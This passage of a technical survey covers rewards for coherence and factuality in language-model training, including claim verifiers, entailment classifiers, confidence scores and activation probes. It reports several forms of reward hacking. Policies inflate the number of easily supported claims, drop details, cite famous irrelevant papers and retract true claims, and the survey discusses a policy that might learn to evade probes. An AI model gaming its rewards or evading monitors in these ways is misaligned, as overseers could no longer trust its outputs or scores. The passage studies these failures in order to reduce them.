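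*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists faults that appeared in stories during training and the penalties its method added in response. Some stories continued past their natural ending with one epilogue after another. In others, characters delivered long philosophical lectures, or exchanged dramatic lines that contradicted each other and sounded deep but had no coherent meaning. In that last case, preference training had made the writing less coherent, but the reward model still favoured it.

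### Whether coherence is an easier target than truth

All the evidence for coherence is in the text, so a scorer doesn't need to search for sources, and the correct score doesn't change over time. Training examples also cost almost nothing. In G-Eval, GPT-4's scores correlated more strongly with expert ratings for coherence (0.58) than for faithfulness to the source article (0.51), which is some evidence that coherence is easier to score.

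However, readers may disagree about coherence even when they have the evidence in front of them. The experts in SummEval still disagreed most about coherence and relevance after discussing their largest disagreements and revising their scores. They agreed much more about faithfulness, probably because they could settle disputes by checking the article. There is no equivalent source to check when judging whether a paragraph flows.

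Models also miss obvious contradictions. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025), models rated coherent and incoherent stories on a seven-point scale. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, rated the coherent stories only 1.66 points higher on average, although the models' internal activity did distinguish the two groups. These are older models, and newer ones may do better. Still, the results together suggest that scoring coherence takes less effort than scoring truth but is no easier to do accurately. The exceptions are repetition and scrambled order, which a capable policy seldom produces unless its reward encourages them.

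### Fluent falsehoods

A coherence scorer usually has nothing to check a claim against. *TrustJudge* (2025) gives its judges separate instructions for coherence and factuality. The coherence instructions cover logical flow, structure, consistent argument, organisation and readability, and only the factuality instructions cover whether the information is correct. A judge that follows the coherence instructions should score the false account of Murakami's Nobel Prize as highly as an equally well-written account of Fosse's, so the reward does not steer the policy toward the true one.

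Expert ratings in SummEval show that more coherent summaries can be less faithful to their sources. GPT-2's summaries averaged 3.63 out of 5 for coherence and 3.40 for faithfulness, while those by another system, Fast-abs-rl, averaged 2.38 and 4.67. A reward for coherence alone would favour GPT-2's summaries, which contained more unsupported claims.

Fixing incoherence sometimes removes a false claim. One summary that Fabbri and colleagues reprint begins with a tourist, David Meadwell, who filmed an incident outside Buckingham Palace, and continues "he lost his footing". A guard slipped, but "he" refers to Meadwell. The experts marked the summary down for both coherence and faithfulness. A coherence reward could discourage such mistakes, as well as invented claims that contradict another part of the answer.

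Rewarding coherence could also encourage inventions that fit the surrounding text. If the policy has learned where a scientist studied and what she later discovered, but nothing about the years between, a biography without invention will have a gap. An invented research post would fill it, and a scorer that gives the smoother version a higher score would reinforce the invention. Readers might also find that version more convincing, because contradictions and awkward jumps are among the few warnings they can notice without looking anything up.

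The evidence for this effect on readers is indirect. Bosselut et al. and Cho et al. asked people which text was better, not whether they believed it. The closest evidence is an experiment by Wen et al., in which arguments for false conclusions became more consistent and more persuasive. However, the rewards in that experiment imitated human judgements and did not measure coherence itself.

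## Scoring hallucination by checking claims against evidence

A verifier checks a text's claims against evidence, which a coherence scorer does not do. Three systems established the usual steps of extracting claims, retrieving evidence, judging each claim and combining the verdicts. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) scored biographies against Wikipedia. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, 2024) covered more topics and used Google Search instead of Wikipedia. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) then checked only statements that an outside source could confirm or refute. Researchers built all three to evaluate finished models and only later used them as rewards.

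### Extracting the claims

A single sentence often contains both true and false claims. Min and colleagues counted an average of 4.4 facts per sentence in biographies written by an early version of ChatGPT, and 40% of the sentences combined supported and unsupported facts. FActScore therefore uses a language model to split text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information.

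Splitting a sentence into claims can remove the context that gives them meaning. From a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, FActScore extracts "His notable film credits include The Game." This works when the verifier compares every fact with Flaherty's own Wikipedia page, but "his" doesn't identify him in a web search. SAFE therefore calls a language model again for each claim to replace vague references, and once more to discard claims irrelevant to the question. When Song and colleagues tried SAFE's extraction on five texts, the relevance filter removed 11% of 211 claims, but more than half of those were relevant.

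VeriScore needs no such repairs because its extractor reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace "his" with "Lanny Flaherty" as it writes the claim. It also skips opinions, advice and fiction, which FActScore and SAFE pass on to the verifier as if they were factual claims. Three raters compared the claim lists from SAFE and VeriScore for 120 texts and chose VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. The comparison somewhat favoured VeriScore, because Song and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance filter to save time and money, and the filter might have removed some statements the raters disliked.

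The score also depends on how finely the extractor splits a sentence. SAFE split a description of Longwood House into four claims: it is a place, it is a Napoleonic museum, it is one of the best such museums, and it is one of the best in the world. A true sentence like this earns credit four times, and even if the museum is mediocre, "Longwood House is a place" still counts as supported. A policy trained on such a scorer could raise its reward by writing sentences that split into many easily supported claims.

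### Finding evidence and reaching a verdict

To check a claim, FActScore retrieves passages from Wikipedia, appends the claim, and has a language model judge it true or false. Min and colleagues count a claim as supported if a chosen source backs it, which does not guarantee that the claim is true. Their method assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. They chose to score biographies against Wikipedia because these assumptions roughly hold there.

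Even so, some verdicts were doubtful. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 claims by the search engine Perplexity that human annotators had marked as unsupported. Five were subjective, such as praise copied from a journalist, and three were annotation errors. One of those errors involved the claim that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul*, which the newspaper's Wikipedia page confirms but his own does not.

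VeriScore uses the claim itself as a Google query and gives the verifier up to ten results, each with a title, a link and a short extract. The verifier should accept a claim only if the results support every part of it. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims using the same kind of evidence. The annotators found 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported".

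Most unsupported claims are therefore not known to be false. For 15 of the inconclusive claims, Song and colleagues read the full web pages, then searched further. They confirmed one claim and found weak evidence against another. Two were too vague to check, and the other eleven remained unresolved. A reward based on these verdicts discourages a true but obscure statement as strongly as an invented one, so training probably pushes the policy towards facts that are easy to find online.

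Explanations are especially hard to verify. One answer stated that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. A search might confirm both the victory and the reputation without confirming that one strengthened the other. Song and colleagues found that long claims about causes and achievements are often judged inconclusive, so this kind of reward may favour a list of dates over an account of why something happened.

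The choice of evidence source also affects the scores. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google searches with a Wikipedia retriever to save money. Across answers, the two methods' counts of supported claims had a correlation of 0.93, and their counts of unsupported claims had a correlation of 0.82. The agreement is good, but it is weaker for unsupported claims, which a hallucination penalty depends on.

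### Turning the verdicts into one number

The three biographies of the little-known scientist show how much depends on the last step. Answer A has 15 supported claims out of 20, B has 2 out of 2, and C, which is mostly off topic, has 38 out of 40. If F is the number of supported claims and T the total, four common formulas give these scores:

| Formula | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
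| Precision: F ÷ T | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.95 | B |
| Smoothed precision: F ÷ (T + 1) | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.93 | C |
| All or nothing: 1 if every claim has support, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | B |
| F1@K, with K = 26 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.97 | C |

The answers and verdicts are the same in every row, so which answer scores highest depends only on the formula. Answer A doesn't score highest in any row. If the policy had generated these three answers as one GRPO group, A would fall below the group's average under the first three formulas, and the update would make answers like it less likely.

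FActScore uses precision and leaves refusals out of the average, so a model can raise its score by saying less or by answering only easy questions. Min and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of facts alongside the score. They rejected the all-or-nothing rule used in stricter earlier work because it gives zero both to a biography with two-thirds of its facts supported and to one with only a tenth supported.

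Chen and colleagues use smoothed precision in their reward. The added 1 avoids division by zero when an answer contains no claims. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that it also makes the answer with more claims score higher when two answers have equal precision. With three correct claims instead of two, answer B would score 0.75 and overtake A. The effect fades quickly as the number of claims grows. Ten correct claims score 0.91, and adding ten more, one of them wrong, leaves the score at about 0.90. Smoothing therefore discourages the very shortest answers but gives a cautious policy little reason to write a full biography.

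F1@K, which VeriScore takes over from SAFE, puts more weight on detail. It defines recall as F ÷ K, with a maximum of 1, and then combines precision and recall in a harmonic mean:

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

K is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full recall. Song and colleagues set K for each type of task to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they tested, which was 26 for biographies and 11 for ordinary chatbot conversations. Answer A's recall is 15 ÷ 26, or 0.58, and B's is 0.08. VeriScore is still in use. It is the main test in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), with GPT-5 as the checker.

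This recall counts any supported claims. It doesn't measure coverage, because nobody has listed the facts that the answer should contain. The choice of K can also change the score a great deal. On one set of long factual questions that Bang and colleagues describe, GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 out of 100 when K was 64 and 66.4 when K was 178. If K were 2 in the example, B would score a perfect 1 and beat both other answers.

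Chen and colleagues reward detail separately, by adding a weight times log(1 + F) to the smoothed precision. With natural logarithms and an illustrative weight of 0.1, A scores 0.99, B 0.78 and C 1.29. This brings A above B but widens C's lead. Their reward therefore also includes a bonus when a language model judges the answer better than one from the original model. If only A earned the bonus, a bonus above about 0.30 would put it ahead of C.

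Removing the irrelevant claims is a more direct way to deal with C. The human annotators in *FActScore* could mark a fact as irrelevant, and the published percentages count such facts against the answer, but the automatic version has no such label. Suppose that only four of C's claims concern the scientist and that all four have support. If the scorer discards the rest, smoothed precision gives C 4 ÷ 5, or 0.80, which is still higher than A's score. F1@26 gives C only 0.27, and A finally ranks first with 0.65. A developer who wants answers like A therefore needs both a relevance filter and a formula that rewards detail. The filter matters for real answers too. Amatya and colleagues found that removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every training method that produced long answers.

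### Entailment rewards for summaries

When the policy works from a supplied document, the verifier can skip the search for evidence. It only has to decide whether the document entails the text, meaning that the text must be true if the document is. Researchers have trained classifiers for this task, known as natural language inference, on large public collections of sentence pairs.

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, turned such a classifier into a reward. Their policy was T5, a Google language model, which they had already trained to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. The classifier read the article and the finished summary, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to entailment. With natural logarithms, a probability of 90% gives a reward of −0.11 and a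 probability of 1% gives −4.6, so the policy loses most on summaries that the classifier confidently rejects. The full reward at each token was

(1 − α) × entailment reward + α × KL term,

where the entailment reward is zero until the last token and a larger α keeps the policy closer to the original summariser.

Roit and colleagues trained two versions of their largest model, which has 11 billion parameters. The version with the weaker KL term also sampled more varied summaries during training, so the two versions differ in more than α. For 100 articles, three people rated each summary with yes-or-no answers.

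| | Before reinforcement learning | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries the classifier accepts | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Rated faithful to the article | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Rated as covering the important points | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Rated concise | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

Faithfulness doubled under the weaker KL term, and people could still understand almost all the summaries. The classifier was also more useful as a reward than as a filter. When Roit and colleagues used it to remove unfaithful training examples and then trained the summariser in the ordinary way, raters judged only 31.3% of its summaries faithful.

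The summaries became 18% shorter with α at 0.1. The researchers examined 60 cases from the other version in which the classifier's verdict on a summary had changed during training, usually from rejection to acceptance. In 27 of them the policy had dropped a detail. One summary, for example, had mentioned that the police had arrested two people on suspicion of manslaughter, but later mentioned only that two people were under arrest. These omissions seem to have done little harm, since raters thought the shorter summaries covered the important points better. The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, shortened its summaries much more, to half the length of the human ones, which Roit and colleagues call reward hacking.

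The classifier accepted 95% of the best version's summaries, but the raters found only 57% faithful. The raters had strict instructions to answer "no" for any slight deviation, but the classifier also missed a particular kind of error. Of 39 summaries that most raters rejected, 28 contained a small addition such as a name, number or job title, and the classifier had accepted most of these. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article never mentioned his job. He had in fact been an ambassador, and the classifier may have relied on facts learned in training instead of on the article. Training can't remove errors that the reward fails to detect, and this reward would even let the policy add outside facts to a summary as long as the classifier had also learned them.

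### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Chen and colleagues check only the claims in the final answer, but Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, argue for checking the reasoning too. They looked at 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly but its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, got wrong. They traced most of the errors to incorrect reasoning steps. A reward for the final answer alone doesn't indicate which step was wrong.

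The method splits the reasoning into sentences, and a language model compares each one with evidence supplied for the question. A sentence scores +1 if the evidence entails it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. The total reward is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is correct. For example, if the evidence entails two of four sentences, contradicts one and does neither for the fourth, the average is 0.25, and a correct answer brings the total to 1.25.

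The sentence scores also change the update. Ordinary GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a false sentence in a good answer becomes more likely. Li and Ng reverse the sign of the advantage for false sentences in above-average answers, making them less likely, and for supported sentences in below-average answers, making them more likely. They report fewer hallucinations and better mathematical reasoning in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

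They also argue that this helps when the policy always gives the same wrong answer, because a reward for correctness is then always zero and provides nothing to learn from. Sentence scores can distinguish between such attempts only if the evidence supports some better than others. If every answer in the group receives the same total, the advantage is zero, and reversing its sign has no effect.

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) also supports checking the steps. In its experiments, small reasoning models answered questions from supplied documents. Training them using GRPO with a reward for only the final answer made unfaithful reasoning more common behind correct answers. Such reasoning would mislead a reader who used it to check the answer, and the same kind of reasoning may produce wrong answers to harder questions.

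Reasoning includes guesses that the model later rejects. If it writes "Perhaps she studied in Paris" and then corrects itself, a sentence-by-sentence verifier may penalise the guess, even though considering it may have helped. The policy can also raise the average score, as it can raise precision, by restating the evidence or leaving out difficult steps. Li and Ng assume that each question comes with relevant evidence, but an open-ended request for a biography does not. If the reader sees only the final answer, it probably makes sense to check that answer first, and to check the reasoning too if reliable evidence is available.

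### Time, hardware and money

Min and colleagues put the cost of checking one biography by hand at $4, because each answer typically contains 26 to 41 claims. Automatic checking is not always much cheaper. When Song and colleagues ran VeriScore with commercial language models, 400 answers cost $1,038, or about $2.60 each. They then trained small open models to do the same work. On a single graphics card, these models took about 36 seconds to extract the claims from an answer and 0.7 seconds to verify each claim.

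This is fast enough to test a finished model but slow for training. Chen and colleagues report that the original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer. At that rate, checking the 16,000 answers in their experiment one at a time would take about 22 days. They sent all the sentences, searches and claims in parallel to a pool of servers running Llama 3.3 70B, which cut the time to under five seconds per answer, or about 22 hours in total. This requires running many copies of a large model, so the verifier may need more hardware than a small policy does. *VeriFastScore* (2025) also tries to make VeriScore faster.

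An entailment reward is far simpler to run, because the classifier processes the document and the summary only once. But Roit and colleagues' classifier had 11 billion parameters, as many as their largest policy, and it gave one score for the whole text. That is adequate for a one-sentence summary, but in a long report a single score would not show which sentence was unfaithful.

### Checking only that a citation exists

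Some claims can be checked without a language model. In a student project at Stanford, Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to cite real papers when it answered medical questions. A program looked up each reference in two public indexes, CrossRef and OpenAlex, and compared the title, authors, journal and year. In a small test it accepted no invented references and rejected about 8% of real ones. The reward was

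(real references − 2 × invented references) ÷ all references − 0.1 × share of sentences without a citation,

or −1 if the answer cited nothing. Training used a single A100 graphics card and took about a minute per step.

On 40 test questions with four answers each, the share of invented references fell from 85.5% to 76.7%, and the number of real ones rose from 168 to 287. Goyal found no increase in duplicated references or other tricks. The improvement is real, but most references were still invented, and further training made the results slightly worse.

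The formula also has a flaw that the policy never exploited. Goyal set the reward for citing nothing at −1 to discourage it, but an answer with citations scores above −1 only if more than a third of its references are real. Even the best version averaged −1.31, so the policy would have scored higher by citing nothing. It probably didn't learn this because it almost always cited something, so training had few examples without citations to reinforce.

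A fixed lookup won't accept a plausible title if no such paper exists, whereas a learned judge might. But the lookup doesn't check whether a paper supports the sentence that cites it. On one specialised question, the trained model shifted towards citing famous papers on other subjects. It also cited the *New England Journal of Medicine* more often. Such references are easier to remember correctly, and the reward scores them as highly as relevant ones. A reader who follows the link will find a real paper, and may trust the answer more than it deserves.

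### What developers report using

According to a published summary of the *Kimi K2* report, the Kimi team trained a judge to check faithfulness sentence by sentence as part of training Kimi K2, an open-weight model. Such a judge can identify the unsupported part of a long answer, which Roit and colleagues' classifier could not. It would still accept an error that appears in the source.

The faithfulness judge is one of several scorers. *Kimi K2* (2025), the team's technical report, describes reinforcement learning that combines automatically verifiable rewards with a "self-critique rubric reward", in which the model rates its own outputs against written criteria. Kimi's website lists mathematics and competition programming as examples of verifiable tasks, and writing a research report as one that people usually consider non-verifiable. A research report contains many claims that a VeriScore-style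 verifier could check, but also judgements about emphasis and relevance that it could not. Self-critique can score those judgements with little extra work, but it will probably miss false claims that the model treats as true.

Chen and colleagues at Meta have released the code for their web-search reward, which shows that training against live searches is practical for a large company. They present it as a research experiment, not as the way Meta trains its products. The two cases show that developers can reward supported claims during training, but they are too few to indicate how common the practice is.

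## Scoring hallucination from what the model itself seems to know

Searching for evidence on every claim is slow, even with the pool of servers that Chen and colleagues used. Several research groups have instead tried using the large amount of information a language model has already learned in training. They estimate the model's confidence in each claim and reward answers made of high-confidence claims.

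One motive for scoring hallucination from the model's own confidence is to save money. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) also points out that some specialised subjects have no good reference text to search. A third motive is to match the policy's answers to what it has learned. Suppose the policy guesses that a little-known scientist was born in 1931 and happens to be right. A web search supports the claim, so the update encourages guessing, and the next guess will probably be wrong. A confidence score would be low for both guesses.

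All of this assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence in its claims matches how often they are true. For example, about 70% of the claims to which it assigns 70% confidence should be true. If the model is confident in false claims, the reward trains the policy to repeat them.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Tian and colleagues measured confidence by asking the same question many times. GPT-3.5 split each biography into claims and turned each claim into a question. The questions have to be specific, because a vague question can itself make the model look unsure. For example, "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" has to become "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", because "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could also get the answer "basketball".

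Llama 1 7B, a small Meta model, then answered each question 20 times, and a program grouped the matching answers. If 14 answers give Ma's birth year as 1955 and six give 1953, the shares are 0.7 and 0.3. The researchers tried two scores:

maximum confidence = the largest share = 0.7

expected confidence = the sum of the squared shares = 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

If the shares are calibrated, 0.58 is the chance that an answer drawn at random is correct. The biography's score is the average over all its claims.

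Both scores are assigned to the question rather than to the biography's answer, so a biography that says 1953 scores the same as one that says 1955. The ranking favours biographies that stick to subjects on which the model answers consistently, but it does not reward choosing the more likely date.

For training, the researchers sampled ten biographies of each of 288 well-known people, ranked them in pairs and applied DPO. They did the same with answers to medical questions. For comparison, they also ranked the answers with FActScore. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B, with claims counted per answer.

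| Training | Biographies: correct / wrong claims | Accuracy | Medical answers: correct / wrong claims | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating sampled answers | 13.5 / 6.5 | 68.7% | 10.7 / 6.2 | 62.7% |
| Maximum confidence | 11.7 / 3.5 | 78.3% | 12.9 / 5.3 | 70.6% |
| Expected confidence | 12.7 / 3.7 | 79.7% | 12.8 / 5.2 | 71.0% |
| FActScore with Wikipedia | 19.3 / 2.8 | 88.0% | 13.3 / 3.0 | 80.9% |

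Ranking by confidence cut the share of wrong claims by about a third in biographies and a fifth in medical answers. Ranking by retrieval cut it by 62% and 49%, respectively, and the paper's headline reductions of about half also come from retrieval. In biographies, the confidence-trained models stated fewer correct facts than before training, so part of their improvement came from making fewer claims.

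The comparison is somewhat biased against the confidence score. FActScore both ranked the training answers and graded the test answers, which favours the model trained on it. Human raters confirmed a large improvement for the retrieval-trained model but did not check the others. The confidence samples also always came from Llama 1, so when the policy was Llama 2, the score measured an older model's confidence.

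Gains were much smaller for Llama 2 Chat, which had already been through RLHF. Maximum confidence raised its accuracy from 77.4% to 79.5% in biographies and from 61.9% to 62.7% in medical answers, though the number of wrong claims in the medical answers rose. Confidence ranking did better on fluency. In a test of 100 samples, GPT-4 rated the confidence-trained models more fluent than the imitation-trained model 75% to 80% of the time, compared with only 33% for the retrieval-trained model.

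### A checklist of what the base model can state

A reward for confidence alone does little to encourage the policy to include everything it has learned. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Baidu added a reward for this. They used Qwen2.5, a family of open models.

They did the compute-heavy work before reinforcement learning began. They sampled answers from the base model, which had only next-token training, and extracted the claims. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then checked each claim against a copy of Wikipedia. After removing duplicates and trivial facts, they kept the supported claims as a factual checklist, with about 11 items per question for the 14-billion-parameter model.

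The same verdicts were used to train a truthfulness reward model, a copy of the base model fine-tuned to estimate the probability that a claim is true. The training data contained two supported claims for every refuted one. The 7-billion-parameter version classified about 82% of test claims correctly, compared with 78% for the base model when it was shown only a few examples.

During reinforcement learning, a small verifier compares the checklist with the policy's answer and marks each item as consistent, contradictory or missing. The main part of the best-performing reward was

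¼ × recall + ¼ × precision + ½ × truthfulness.

Recall is the share of checklist items that the answer states correctly. Precision is the share of the items it addresses that it states correctly, and truthfulness is the average probability over every claim in the answer. Suppose an answer gets six of ten items right, contradicts one and omits three, and its claims average 0.8. The reward is 0.15 for recall, 0.21 for precision and 0.40 for truthfulness, or 0.76 in total. Smaller terms cover general quality, length and format.

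This recall comes closer to measuring coverage than the F ÷ K used in F1@K, because a digression matches nothing on the checklist even if it is true. The mostly off-topic answer C in the earlier example would score low on recall, but its digression would still score high on the truthfulness term.

Li and colleagues tested each part of the reward on the 14-billion-parameter model. The table's first results column shows the share of supported claims in biographies. The other two show results on LongWiki, a set of long questions built from Wikipedia pages, where an answer needs 32 supported claims for full recall.

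| Reward | Biographies: precision | LongWiki: precision | LongWiki: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 46.8% | 43.5% | 66.1% |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 42.4% | 67.8% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 72.4% | 36.9% |
| Both | 61.2% | 55.2% | 68.1% |
| FActScore with retrieval | 54.8% | 47.3% | 53.2% |

Training on the truthfulness reward alone produced the most accurate but least informative answers. When GPT-4.1 compared answers to another set of long questions, those from the model trained only for truthfulness beat the base model's just 37% of the time, while those from the model trained on both rewards did so 95% of the time.

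The combined reward didn't beat retrieval-based rewards in every comparison. When training started from a model already fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the FActScore reward gave higher precision on LongWiki (64.7% against 59.7%), while the combined reward gave much higher recall (66.3% against 47.2%). The combined reward had a clearer advantage in speed, taking about 2 seconds to score an answer when the steps ran in parallel, compared with roughly 11 for FActScore or VeriScore, though it first needed a one-off preparation of 20 hours.

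The labels came from Wikipedia, so the paper's description of its rewards as free of external knowledge is true only of the reinforcement learning stage. The 72-billion-parameter model that supplied those labels also judged most of the test answers, so any systematic mistakes it makes would affect both the labels and the test results and go unnoticed.

### Probes as rewards

As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small network trained to use these activations to predict some property of the text, such as whether a claim is false. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally, used probes to train Google's open model Gemma 3 12B.

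The probes needed labels first. Gemma answered about 21,000 factual questions, four times each, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, extracted nearly 5 million claims and checked them by web search. It checked every claim twice, and the researchers treated conflicting verdicts as unresolved. About 65% of the claims were supported and 23% were not. Two probes then monitor the policy's answers, and two others supply the reward:

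| Probe | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Localisation | Whether a token belongs to the same claim as the token before it |
| Classification | Whether a claim is hallucinated |
| Retraction | Whether a retraction withdraws the right error |
| Correction | Whether a correction replaces the error with something true |

When the classification probe gives a claim at least a 70% chance of being hallucinated, the policy receives its own answer back, with the claim marked as possibly false. It must then write a short passage that maintains, retracts or corrects the claim. In one example, the policy had written that the European Commission blocked a merger of Siemens and Alstom's rail businesses in 2005, but the decision came in 2019. The policy retracted the claim, writing that it was not aware of such a decision in 2005 and that the reader should check.

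Only these short passages receive a reward, not the original answer. Prasad and colleagues describe the reward as the product of three scores: whether the passage is legible, whether it is substantive and on topic, and the probability from the correction or retraction probe. The untrained Gemma judges the first two by reading the text. Because the scores are multiplied, a vague passage receives no reward, however high the probe's probability.

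The detailed rules differ slightly. An illegible or overlong passage earns −0.2, and maintaining the claim earns zero. A good correction can earn up to 0.95, but a retraction is scaled down to at most about 0.62, because admitting uncertainty is easier than supplying the right fact. A further penalty on retractions grows whenever they exceed 40% of the passages.

The policy first learned to retract hallucinations, which was easier than fixing them. After 60 training steps, it correctly retracted about half of the hallucinations that the probes caught but fixed fewer than 3%, a lower share than before training. By step 360, it fixed about 17% and correctly retracted 36%, presumably because the penalty had taken effect.

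Reading the probes cost about $3,800 in computing over the first 300 steps. The researchers estimate that having Gemini grade the same passages would have cost at least $344,000 in search fees. Their comparison leaves out the cost of the labels used to train the probes, which would be roughly $60,000 at the same price per search, though a developer could reuse the probes in later runs.

### Where the 58% reduction comes from

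According to the abstract, the resulting system is 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original Gemma. That figure covers both the trained policy and the probes, which keep running while it answers. For each flagged claim, the policy writes 32 candidate passages, and the system takes the most common action and keeps the passage with the highest probe score. The published counts, averaged over three training runs, are as follows.

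| System | Hallucinations per answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy alone | 15.8 | 10 points |
| With corrections placed in the text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After subtracting resolved claims | 7.4 | 13 points |

A user who ran the trained policy without the probes would therefore get a 10% reduction. This is still of some interest, because training never rewarded the original answers and the reduction did not come simply from making fewer claims. The policy still made about 63 claims per answer, as many as before.

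Most of the reduction comes from placing corrections in the answer as the policy writes it. Once the text contains a correction such as "actually, let me check that", the policy makes fewer errors in what follows. The answers also contain about 7% fewer claims, which accounts for a small part of the reduction. Much of the reduction doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. With the same probes and its own corrections placed in the text, the untrained Gemma reached a reduction of about 31%.

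The last 13 points come from flagged claims that the policy fixes or retracts, minus the true claims it spoils. The policy retracts 36% of the hallucinations caught and fixes 22%, so most "resolved" claims are retracted.

The interruptions make the text less coherent, an effect the paper doesn't measure. By its counts, an answer contains about six of them. Gemini chose the trained policy's answers over the original model's 50.9% of the time, but those answers had no corrections inserted. Someone reading a biography might well prefer a text that had been revised before they saw it.

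### Why the score comes from a frozen model

During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the policy's text, so the policy can affect the score only through the words it writes. If the probes read the policy's own activations, training could reinforce changes to those activations that improve the score without making the text any more accurate.

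This seems to have worked for 360 steps. Gemini's grades, which don't use the probes, improved along with the reward. The success rate of interventions on real hallucinations rose from 17% before training to 52% after, with no selection among 32 candidates. Running the probes on the trained policy at test time gave almost the same results as running them on the frozen copy. Prasad and colleagues accept that further training might still teach the policy to evade the probes. Freezing the model also doesn't stop the policy from finding words that the probes overrate.

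The paper reports no outright collapse into reward hacking, but its appendices contain several warnings. The policy is never rewarded for maintaining a claim, so after training it almost never does, even when the probe has flagged a true claim by mistake. The original Gemma maintained more than a third of these wrongly flagged claims. The trained policy now fails to maintain about one of them per answer.

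The policy sometimes retracts true claims. Among 20 randomly chosen examples, answers questioned the existence of Soft Actor-Critic, a well-known learning algorithm, and of *Eisner v. Macomber*, a real Supreme Court tax case. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken intervention spoiled the rest of the answer. One answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* alternated between discussing the case and claiming never to have heard of it.

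Several of the corrections that Gemini graded as successful replace a specific false claim with a vague, safe one. In one case, the policy withdrew an invented 2010 study and wrote instead that numerous studies had explored the subject. This is an improvement, but it still doesn't give readers a reference if they wanted one.

### Confident errors

The main objection to all these methods is that a model can be confidently and consistently wrong. If a model names Haruki Murakami as the 2023 Nobel laureate in all 20 samples, the agreement score is a perfect 1, and training makes the false claim more likely. This kind of reward is least able to remove systematic misconceptions, which a model may have picked up from many web pages.

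The usual reply is that the probabilities are well calibrated. Tian and colleagues cite earlier studies that found this for large models. Prasad and colleagues tested their own probes on held-out answers and found that predicted probabilities closely matched observed frequencies. Given one hallucinated and one supported claim, their classification probe rated the hallucinated one as riskier 94% of the time.

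This answers only part of the objection. Calibration describes averages, so a perfectly calibrated score of 95% is still wrong for one claim in twenty, or about three in an answer with 60 claims. Nothing in the score distinguishes those three from the rest. In use, the Goodfire probes caught only 56% to 61% of hallucinations. Some of the others probably fell just short of the 70% threshold, but the policy received no prompt to correct any of them.

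External labels help more, because a probe or reward model trained on search results learns to predict truth. It can mark down a claim that the language model would repeat every time, if the activations or wording reveal the error. Li and colleagues included a baseline that rewards the language model's own estimate that its statements are true. Its precision in biographies was 52.0%, compared with 69.6% for their truthfulness model alone, although the two methods may differ in other respects. Li and colleagues still acknowledge that relying on the base model's knowledge could reinforce its mistakes.

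The Goodfire experiment also suggests that a model's activations hold information that it does not express in its written output. The untrained Gemma wrote 256 candidate passages for each flagged claim. Using a probe to choose among them resolved 34% of the hallucinations caught. Using Gemma's own written scores out of ten resolved 22%, little better than the 17% from a single attempt. An earlier policy that the team trained on such scores hallucinated more, though they did not repeat that run with the final method.

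Prasad and colleagues propose sending a claim to a more resource-intensive verifier whenever the probe's score is uncertain. That would avoid many searches, but if the probe gave a claim a confident but wrong score, the claim would never reach the verifier. A developer could catch some of these errors by also running searches on a random sample of the claims that the probe rates as safe.

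## Testing a scorer before training on it

A developer can find many of a scorer's faults before training by running it on answers that people have already checked. The developer can first measure how often the scorer agrees with careful labels, then its rates of false positives and false negatives, its calibration, and its results by topic, by length and on the policy's own answers. These tests cost little compared with a training run. At Min and colleagues' estimate of $4 per biography, labelling 1,000 claims would cost about $100 to $150, or a few times more if several people check each claim.

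### Agreement with careful labels

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models and language-model judges on 1,865 prompts, most of them from real chatbot users. The factuality part has 475 prompts, each with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. The scorer has to give the accurate answer the highest score, which random guessing would do 25% of the time.

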